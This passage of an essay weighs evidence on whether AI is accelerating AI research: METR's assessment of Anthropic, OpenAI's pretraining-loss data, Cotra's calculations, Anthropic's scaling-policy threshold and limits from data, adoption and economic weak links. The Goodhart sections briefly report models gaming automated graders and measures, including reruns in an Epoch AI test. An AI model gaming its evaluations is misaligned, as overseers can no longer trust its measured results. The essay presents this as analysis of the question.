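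Growth becomes exponential here because every round multiplies speed by the same factor. If every round added the same amount instead, growth would become linear. If the factor grew each round, so that capability went from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256 in successive three-month rounds, growth would stay faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Ord thinks such growth is much more likely than growth towards a vertical asymptote, because generation times seem very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero.

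For practical purposes, the pace of progress is the progress made in each generation divided by the generation time. To make progress ten times faster, each generation must bring two and a half years' worth of progress at the old rate if generations take three months, but only ten months' worth if they take one month.

### How short a training run could become

Training a new leading model is probably the longest wait in software research, and it can take three months or more. Epoch AI finds that training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold per year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. Companies would reach that limit around 2027 if the trend continued.

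A long run has a cost because the company commits to the methods and chips it has at the start. Suppose it wants the best possible model by a certain date, and methods and chips together improve at a proportional rate g. If the run takes T years, the company can wait until T years before the deadline to start. A longer run does more computation but uses older technology, so the result is proportional to

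T × e^(−gT)

which is largest when T = 1/g. A best length of nine months corresponds to improvement of about 3.8-fold per year. If improvement were ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about 27 days. This is a simplified calculation, but it suggests that today's training times are partly a choice. An AI company in the middle of an explosion would have a strong reason to choose shorter runs.

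One way for a company to shorten training runs is to use efficiency gains for speed. If a new method halves the computation needed for a model of a given ability, the company can train that model in half the time or train for just as long and get a better one, but it can't get the full benefit of both. The savings that are easy to attribute to AI have also been modest so far. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of a language model by 1%, which is less than a day of a three-month run.

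The company could also use more of its chips for the run. If final training runs take 10% of its research compute, using all of it could shorten a 90-day run to nine days, provided the work can be spread over ten times as many chips without loss. All experiments would have to stop during those nine days. The limits from waiting time and compute are therefore linked, since a company can ease one only by tightening the other.

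The third way is to leave the underlying model alone and keep improving it through post-training and better tools. Some of these improvements take as little as a day to make and test. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that selected post-training improvements are equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. That is two to five doublings, which could come very quickly. They expect the returns to diminish eventually, after which the speed of progress would again depend on how long it takes to train new models.

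None of this shows how short the cycle could get, and Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on this. Ord suggests governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and the stage of post-training in which models learn from automatically checked answers. Those figures would be easier to obtain than r, and a steady fall in them would be an early sign that the loop is speeding up.

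### How far away the physical limits are

Davidson and colleagues estimate very roughly that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before it reaches physical limits. They suppose the first AI to match top human experts takes about 10^29 operations to train. A human brain uses perhaps 10^24 while it learns, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 100,000-fold gain. They guess a 10-million-fold gain beyond the brain might be possible, with very wide uncertainty.

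A trillionfold gain is about 40 doublings, which would take ten years at three months per doubling and a little over three years at one month. Davidson and colleagues think the fastest conceivable pace might be about one doubling per day, or 100 times the recent rate. They describe this as a theoretical limit, not a forecast. At that pace, all 40 doublings would take less than six weeks.

A distant ceiling hardly affects growth until the end. In the usual equation for growth that levels off,

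dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A / M)

M is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below it. When A is a thousandth of M, growth is only 0.1% slower than it would be with no ceiling. At a tenth of M it is 10% slower, and at half of M, 50% slower. Ord therefore expects that an explosion could go through several phases. Progress would speed up as AI shortened the generation time, continue at a very fast exponential rate once the generation time stopped falling, and level off only later.

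An intelligence explosion could stop well below what physics allows. Ord lists other possible ceilings, including the best that neural networks can do and the information in the training data. Even a trillionfold gain in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) may be less dramatic than it sounds. In recent years, each jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has required about 1,000 times as much effective compute, so a trillionfold gain would amount to about four such jumps.

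Whether the acceleration has time to build up could depend on how large the efficiency gains get before they run out. In the previous section's examples, a tenfold pace required gains of between 370-fold and nearly a millionfold, all far below a trillionfold. But in one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, rapid software progress slows after a gain of about 1,000-fold. Only the most favourable example would reach a tenfold pace before then.

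## Whether AI progress has already accelerated

If AI is already doing useful research, and neither the growing difficulty of finding new ideas nor a shortage of chips has cancelled the benefit, then AI systems should be improving faster than they used to. The pace of progress therefore tests the earlier steps together, and it can be measured without knowing r or the elasticity of substitution. But a faster pace wouldn't prove that AI research was the cause, because a company can also speed up by hiring people, buying chips or finding a better way to train its models.

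### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data. METR published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

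Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team wasn't unanimous. The team wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The judgement rests on interviews, data that only METR saw, and an index of benchmark scores.

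| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times |

At 1.9 times, Anthropic made nearly two years of its earlier progress in one year.

### How the index works

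The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single benchmark is a poor measure of long-run progress because models soon get nearly everything right. The index avoids this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best fit the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

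where s determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If s is 0.1, a model that gains 14 points of capability could go from 20% to 50% on a hard benchmark, but only from 95% to 98.7% on an easy one. The hard benchmark shows the improvement long after the easy one has stopped being useful.

However, the points have no natural unit. The only way to measure how much harder one benchmark is than another is to look at how models do on them, so the spacing of the scale depends on an assumption about how difficulty is distributed. The further apart the hardest tasks are assumed to be, the larger the recent models' gains and the estimated acceleration. Changing this assumption alone moves METR's estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The 95% interval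 covers only the error in each model's score, not the uncertainty about spacing.

The figure of 1.4 for all developers also makes it harder to generalise from Anthropic. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, and otherwise kept the same pace. He acknowledges that public models alone are compatible with this possibility. Adding the latest unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had already published, to 1.9.

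But a jump and a change of pace could both have happened. dprkay (2026), a pseudonymous poster on the forum LessWrong, refits the same chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matches the data quite well. If that is right, part of the apparent doubling came from building a bigger type of model, which Anthropic can't repeat every few months.

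### Separating AI from other causes

METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. This matters because a model's capability depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose each used to triple every year, so that effective compute grew ninefold. Doubling the pace would mean fitting two such years into one, which is 81-fold growth. If efficiency still only tripled, training compute would have to grow 27-fold per year. METR could check for such a jump because it had the company's figures on training compute.

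Some public evidence supports this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*. People often assume the number is higher. But a low total doesn't show how fast the total was growing, so METR's figures are better evidence.

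With training compute excluded, better methods must account for the extra progress. The evidence on why Anthropic was finding them faster is much weaker, and the staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

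METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI's help would be running at about 1.2 times the old pace.

In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. The index for the leading models of all companies had already started rising faster once before, by 90% in April 2024, according to Epoch AI. AI agents were too weak then to explain the change, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before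 answering. According to nostalgebraist, the acceleration was really OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024. Each company's pace has roughly doubled once, at different times.

This fits the size and shape of the change at least as well as METR's account does. It would also explain why the figure for all developers is lower, since the comparison period would already include OpenAI's faster pace. METR's view is compatible with a late start of this kind, because METR attributes much of the initial speed-up to something other than AI. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since then. A new training method usually gives its largest gains early, so something else may have had to sustain the pace, but most of the evidence that AI did so is redacted.

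### What the redactions leave to trust

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help competitors move faster. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

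Outsiders can partly check the claim that progress is faster by testing the public models, but they can't check the 80% figure. At Anthropic's request, METR also withheld its analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take its word that it saw none that would prevent further acceleration.

METR's judgment carries some weight because its staff kept control of their methods and conclusions. The result also went against expectations. Ryan Greenblatt, whose rule of thumb appeared earlier, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. People are more credible when they reach a conclusion that contradicts their own forecasts. But Anthropic could decline METR's requests for information, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations".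 The redacted evidence is probably stronger than the public evidence, but it doesn't seem decisive.

### A sharper break at OpenAI

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement, based on pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model, before any post-training, predicts text it has not seen. A model that gives the correct next word a probability of one half has a lower loss on that word than one that gives it a probability of one tenth. The losses are averaged over a large body of text to produce a single number, and a lower number means better prediction.

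OpenAI released this number, in a form called log-perplexity, for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on part of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

This looks far more dramatic than anything at Anthropic, but an ordinary explanation may account for most of it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pre-training for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model that ended this period as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that applies its accumulated improvements all at once will show a sudden break even if its researchers never worked any faster.

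The loss and the index also measure different things. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, publishes his company's loss curve and stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

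The index for OpenAI's models shows no break matching the one in the loss. The Swedish technology site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR tentatively attributes this mismatch to differences in how well models use longer outputs. The two companies' curves don't confirm each other, because each shows a break that is missing, or at least much smaller, in the other company's preferred measure.

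OpenAI's data on its own research offer some evidence against METR's account. Grendel1209 (2026) observes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that researchers' use of AI there had risen about tenfold since July and the amount of code per person had also risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. If OpenAI's models are almost as good as Anthropic's, one would expect similar gains at OpenAI. This doesn't prove that research is no faster, since AI may help people choose better experiments, but it is what one would expect if chips were scarce.

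### Cotra's calculation

If METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

She first assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so all of the extra progress must come from algorithmic efficiency. In the example above, where efficiency and training compute each supplied half of the old progress, efficiency would have to grow 27-fold each year instead of tripling, which is three years of gains at the old rate. If efficiency had supplied two-thirds of the old progress, it would need two and a half years of gains each year. Cotra thinks a speedup in efficiency gains of 2.5 to 3 times is reasonable, but widens the range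 to 2 to 3 because the size of AI's effect is uncertain.

She next assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally and combine in the Cobb-Douglas form (σ = 1). If compute grows as before, research output is then proportional to the square root of labour, so an efficiency speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Finally, ideas get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. If each improvement takes 50% more work after several months, a sixfold uplift that was enough at the start might need to be ninefold. Cotra estimates that the uplift needed is roughly tenfold, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day, which is much better than having ten times as many researchers.

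The arithmetic is correct, but squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. The table shows how much labour would be required if AI caused the whole acceleration, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Overall pace | Labour needed if efficiency supplied half of earlier progress | Labour needed if it supplied two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 2 times | 9 times | 6.3 times |
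| 3 times | 25 times | 16 times |

The answers METR would find unsurprising therefore imply a figure between about 2 and 25. The figure would be lower still if hiring or reasoning training caused part of the acceleration.

Cotra notes that a tenfold speedup is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence, and the trials with developers showed that such impressions can be far off. Kwa had estimated from the amount of code that Anthropic's researchers were about 2.5 times as fast in the second quarter. On Cotra's assumptions, that would make the overall pace only about 1.3 times as fast.

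Both figures could be right if the uplift grew very quickly between spring and October. It probably did grow, since Anthropic's staff got better models over the summer. But a fourfold increase in about five months seems unlikely, and some of the gap is probably because the pace has less than doubled or because AI is responsible for less of the speedup.

In the earlier example with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.5 between labour and compute capped research effort at twice its old level, so AI labour alone could not make efficiency grow 2.5 or 3 times as fast. At an elasticity of 0.8, a threefold speed-up would take nearly 14 times the labour, compared with 9 times at an elasticity of 1. Anyone who accepts that AI labour has doubled the overall pace therefore has a reason to doubt the most severe estimates of the compute bottleneck, or to doubt METR if they trust those estimates.

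### Which of Naam's points survive

In September 2026, two months before METR's assessment, Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that no acceleration was visible. That was defensible on the public data of the time, but it is harder to defend now that METR has seen a year of scores that include unreleased models. Even the lowest of METR's alternative analyses shows the index rising slightly faster than before, and Anthropic's public models had already suggested a larger acceleration. An acceleration is still not certain, and it is less clear that the industry as a whole has sped up.

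His doubts about what benchmarks measure have held up better. Naam argues that automatically scored tests favour tidy tasks in his November essay, which compared benchmark estimates with real work inside OpenAI and Google. METR's conclusion is limited to well-specified tasks for the same reason, and the pace of progress could double on those tasks while changing much less in open-ended research. But Naam's figures include very little from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable data. He calls it irresponsible to withhold the evidence while announcing that AI will soon double the pace of progress.

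His claim that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself also holds up when checked with METR's numbers. In the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, the loop breaks even if each point on the index raises research effort by about 15%. The refits by dprkay use a current trend of about 29 points per year. If Cotra is right that labour is up tenfold, and all of that increase came in the past year, research effort would have grown by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Spread over 29 points, that is about 4% per point, roughly a quarter of what the loop needs to sustain itself.

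This is slightly closer to the threshold than Naam's range of 5 to 10 times too weak, but it starts from a generous estimate of AI's help. The average could also be misleading, because if nearly all of the benefit came with the last ten points, each of those points raised research effort by about 12%, which isn't far from the threshold. So the loop was probably too weak over the year as a whole, but it could still be approaching the threshold.

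### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules whose current version took effect on 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one of the two ways to meet the policy's threshold for automated research is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest model, Mythos 5.2, doesn't seem close to this.

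The other is a doubled pace, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the baseline rate. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which, on Cotra's reasoning, would be much easier. The new pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. Anthropic meets the threshold if it either observes or expects all this.

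In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it. Anthropic addressed this in its next report, in August, telling the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two.

METR also read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might have crossed the threshold. One of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. Anthropic considered its central estimate more likely too high than too low, but wrote in a passage withheld from the public that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

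Although 1.97 is less than two, the uncertainty is so wide that "roughly two" would have been a better description, as METR suggested. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the threshold hadn't been crossed by July, so METR's complaint is more about what readers were told than about the conclusion.

Anthropic's position then changed in about two weeks. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. In the first version of the filing, on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", not on what it had observed from current models.

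It makes sense to count expectations, because a benchmark score reflects research done months earlier and a company that waits for the scores will always act late. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic hasn't said which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR had to leave the company's forecasts out of its assessment. The announcement is evidence that people with inside knowledge expect the pace to double, but it adds little to METR's evidence that it already has.

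### Doubled or still rising

A doubled pace of AI progress would be a self-sustaining acceleration only if the pace kept rising without more chips or staff. Cotra's projection from the present speed-up to superintelligence within about a year depends on assuming that the speed-up compounds in this way. The last condition in Anthropic's threshold also suggests such compounding, but it is still a judgement about the future.

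Later scores will help settle this, but slowly. The table shows how far the index would rise from its November 2026 level in three hypothetical cases.

| | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace falls back to 15 points a year | 7.5 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Pace stays at 29 points a year | 14.5 | 29 | 43.5 |
| Pace starts at 29 and doubles every year | 17 | 42 | 76 |

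After six months, the steady and accelerating cases are less than 3 points apart, while Epoch AI's confidence interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, is almost 7 points wide. The difference should be clear after a year and obvious after eighteen months. Epoch AI's own analysis of whether capabilities have accelerated compares several curves, including a straight line, a line with one break, a quadratic and an exponential. Some of these are hard to tell apart until enough time has passed for them to diverge.

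The newest data point so far fits steady progress. An unreleased Anthropic model from November scores 186.3, compared with 179.4 for the company's best public model, Fable 5.2. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) calculated that the pace of the previous two releases would have led to a score of about 185 by mid-November.

Even a rising curve would need a correction for growth in chips and staff, since a company that buys compute faster every year can accelerate without any feedback. Timing could provide a better test, and Anthropic records when each model becomes available to most of its employees. If AI is driving the acceleration, a much better internal model should lead, one generation later, to faster gains than in the generation before. Other companies whose researchers use equally capable models should speed up too, though the figure of 1.4 for all developers is only weak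 evidence that they have. If the cause was a late start on reasoning training, the pace should stay level or fall as those gains run out, however good the internal models become.

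## Whether faster AI research leads to extreme effects outside AI research

The fifth step in the chain is that the gains reach the wider world. This requires faster AI research to produce AI with broad abilities, and those abilities to change the world quickly. Anthropic's apparent doubling of pace was on well-specified tasks, and an AI system could become superb at those and still be unable to run a company or develop a medicine.

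### Training on tasks with quick checks

AI learns fastest from tasks that a computer can check automatically. A model attempts a coding problem many times, a program tests each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. The same method works in mathematics if the developer already knows the answer or a proof checker can verify the argument. Each check takes little time or computing power, so the model can practise on a huge number of attempts.

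Most work has no such check. A business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and even then the outcome may be due to luck. Developers can have another AI system grade the plan immediately, but training then teaches the model to produce plans that the grader scores highly. If the grader gives slightly higher scores to confident plans, the model will learn to write increasingly confident plans, whether or not the businesses would make money. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

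Even coding has this problem. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark.

### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed accepts that AI may soon do all AI research but argues that this wouldn't quickly lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in practically every field.

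He thinks AI systems get good at what they practise rather than improving at everything together, so a system could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. He points to Mechanize, which builds training tasks for AI developers, where one engineer spends about a week building a task to correct a single observed failure in a leading model.

For most jobs, AI companies have little material for a model to practise on. The internet contains plenty of writing about negotiation and management, but hardly any record of the steps people took and the results. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the program itself.

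Reed argues that the usual answer, better algorithms that learn from less data, doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist. He also doubts that a data centre could simulate the data, because AI researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand, and a simulation can't show what customers want before they have bought or refused something. AI researchers with only their own tests to go by would appear to be approaching superintelligence, but much of the improvement would disappear outside the lab. Reed calls this a "Goodhart Singularity". He expects AI to transform the world eventually, but only after companies have used it throughout the economy and learned from its failures.

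This is a serious objection, but more efficient learning could greatly shorten the time needed for real-world testing. Suppose an AI system needs 10,000 test flights to learn to design a good drone, and it can make one flight a day. That would take about 27 years. A system that learns a hundred times as efficiently would still need 100 flights, but they would take only a little over three months.

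Reed anticipates this reply and doubts that AI researchers could develop such a good learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Whether he is right depends on whether progress in AI research can be measured inside a data centre.

### Whether AI research is checkable

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks it largely can. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he uses mathematics as a preview. In 2023, AI models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

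As recently as 2025, Interconnects reported no sign that language models were becoming far stronger than any human in a narrow domain, as game-playing programs had. Progress in mathematics has since made that judgement out of date. But proofs are so easy to check that success in mathematics is only weak evidence about work with no way to check the results. Progress within mathematics has also been uneven. Patel quotes Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" or open up profound new fields. A new concept is much harder to assess than a proof. Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, discuss in an interview how it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was a good one.

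Patel draws the opposite conclusion from Ord's point, because AI solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics without being able to ask powerful questions. He thinks AI research needs this ability even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value a fruitful new concept more than most individual proofs. An AI company mainly wants methods that work, and can use one without knowing why it works. Trying thousands of combinations of existing ideas could therefore be a very good way to improve AI, even though it would be a poor way to do mathematics.

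Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty lies in choosing what to measure. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) lists several candidate measures, including the pretraining loss described earlier, how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

These measures are useful but incomplete. Models with about the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in ability, as GPT-4o and o3 did. AI systems doing research can also exploit a measure, as the models in Epoch AI's test did with their reruns. Unfamiliar games are harder to exploit as long as someone keeps making new ones, but a system could master all of them without learning to run a hospital.

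Patel's better argument is that methods carry over between fields more easily than skills do. The transformer was invented to improve translation, and it also proved good at generating images. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them for many other things. A model trained only on mathematics may negotiate poorly, but the same training method might also work for negotiation if someone can supply the practice.

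Patel also accepts that today's models are narrow. GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't do the job of his video editor. Yet it is much better than GPT-3 at basically everything. He thinks that if AI researchers could make another improvement of that size in one year, the result would be generally capable even though the research behind it was narrow. But the companies that built GPT-6 and its predecessors had years of feedback from customers, and researchers confined to a data centre would have less, which weakens the comparison.

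Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes two AI-written research papers that expert reviewers rejected. That test shows a gap, but a single round of testing can't show that the gap is growing. They plan to repeat the tests regularly, which would help to settle this. A gap can also grow while performance improves on both kinds of task.

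In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026), who writes Interconnects, says he now expects AI to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the models dramatically different in nature.

Patel is probably right that AI research can make a lot of progress on measurable targets, and Reed is probably right that the resulting abilities will be uneven. Nobody has measured how much real-world practice a much better learner would still need, so people who have studied the question closely still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, gives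 it more than 50%.

### Data from the physical world

Even an AI system that learns extremely well needs data to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028. Agents doing AI research can produce new data themselves by changing a training method and observing the results, but in fields such as biology they may have to rely on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

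Some better data can come from within AI research, however. A study that Patel commissioned found that improvements in training data between 2019 and 2026 explained more of the progress in pre-training than improvements in network design did. The data improved mainly because AI researchers filtered existing text better and generated new text, which doesn't require expertise in any other field. But this is evidence about text, and the data that Reed thinks are missing are records of people doing things.

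Companies could collect those records by deploying AI, though this takes time. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), Cotra says that products such as self-driving cars are delayed because developers have to wait for the system to encounter failures it can learn from, and because people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

Running more tests at once shortens some waits but not others. Ten thousand cars can collect as much driving data in a day as one car would in 27 years. But if a drug's side effects take two years to appear, giving it to ten times as many patients won't reveal them any sooner. An intelligence explosion would therefore speed up robotics more easily than it would speed up research on ageing.

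### Why adoption may be slow

A highly capable AI system changes little until people use it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) on this point. They call AI "normal" because they expect people and institutions to absorb it gradually, as happened with electricity and the internet. They class those two as normal as well, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They also argue that in work where mistakes are dangerous, use lags decades behind invention.

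One of their examples is a tool made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but much worse in hospitals, where it missed most cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no help when the warning should come before treatment. Hospitals that know about such failures have good reason to test the next tool slowly.

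Kapoor and colleagues still expect the pace of change in society to depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. But they treat bottlenecks as something to investigate and, where possible, ease. If AI finds promising drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years, they want to know whether computer simulations could replace part of the testing and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

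Organisations can sometimes change fast. The software company that told its developers to double their output with AI reached that goal in ten months, largely by giving up human review of many changes. AI companies could also avoid slow customers by taking over whole lines of business themselves, one at a time, as Reed suggests. That seems feasible in advertising or software, where a new firm can start with little more than computers, but it wouldn't shorten a clinical trial or get a power station built.

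### Weak links in the economy

Another reason very capable AI might not produce rapid economic growth is that, as Charles Jones argues, production depends on its weakest links. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, and better engines wouldn't have saved it. Conversable Economist quotes Jones's remark that an ordinary desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

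Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what this implies for AI. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes. Total output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between all the tasks in the economy. The table applies the formula to three shares. Their preferred value of σ is 0.3.

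| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, about 2% of the economy | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all paid work, about a third of the economy | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, infinitely good software would raise output by less than 1%, and even perfect automation of half of all paid work would raise it by less than 20%.

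Assuming that nothing else changes understates these gains. If the people and equipment freed by automating a third of the economy all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, those tasks would yield 1.5 times as much. Total output at σ = 0.3 would then be multiplied by about 1.8 instead of 1.2, which is still a one-time increase and not an explosion.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, including automation's effect on research. They run one simulation with machines improving at the rate seen across American business since 1950, and another with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry have.

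| | Like American business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

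Automation speeds up growth in both simulations, because it leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. But growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak link. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the simulation based on American business, no one could tell from the growth figures whether that will happen until about 75 years have passed.

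These results depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT which tasks in each industry machines had taken over and when. If automation actually happened at half the rate ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage across American business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The choice of historical rates matters even more. At 4% a year, machines would need 17 years to take over half the tasks people still do. An intelligence explosion might produce AI that learns those tasks much faster, and we can't infer how much faster from the computer industry's history. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links. How fast machines take over those links deserves as much attention.

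### Feedback between industries

The simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, produces a much more dramatic result, a singularity within six years.

Progress in one kind of research helps the others. Better software helps engineers design better chips, and better chips let AI companies run more AI systems that do software research. Davidson and colleagues show that growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops, together with the extra research that higher output pays for, are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

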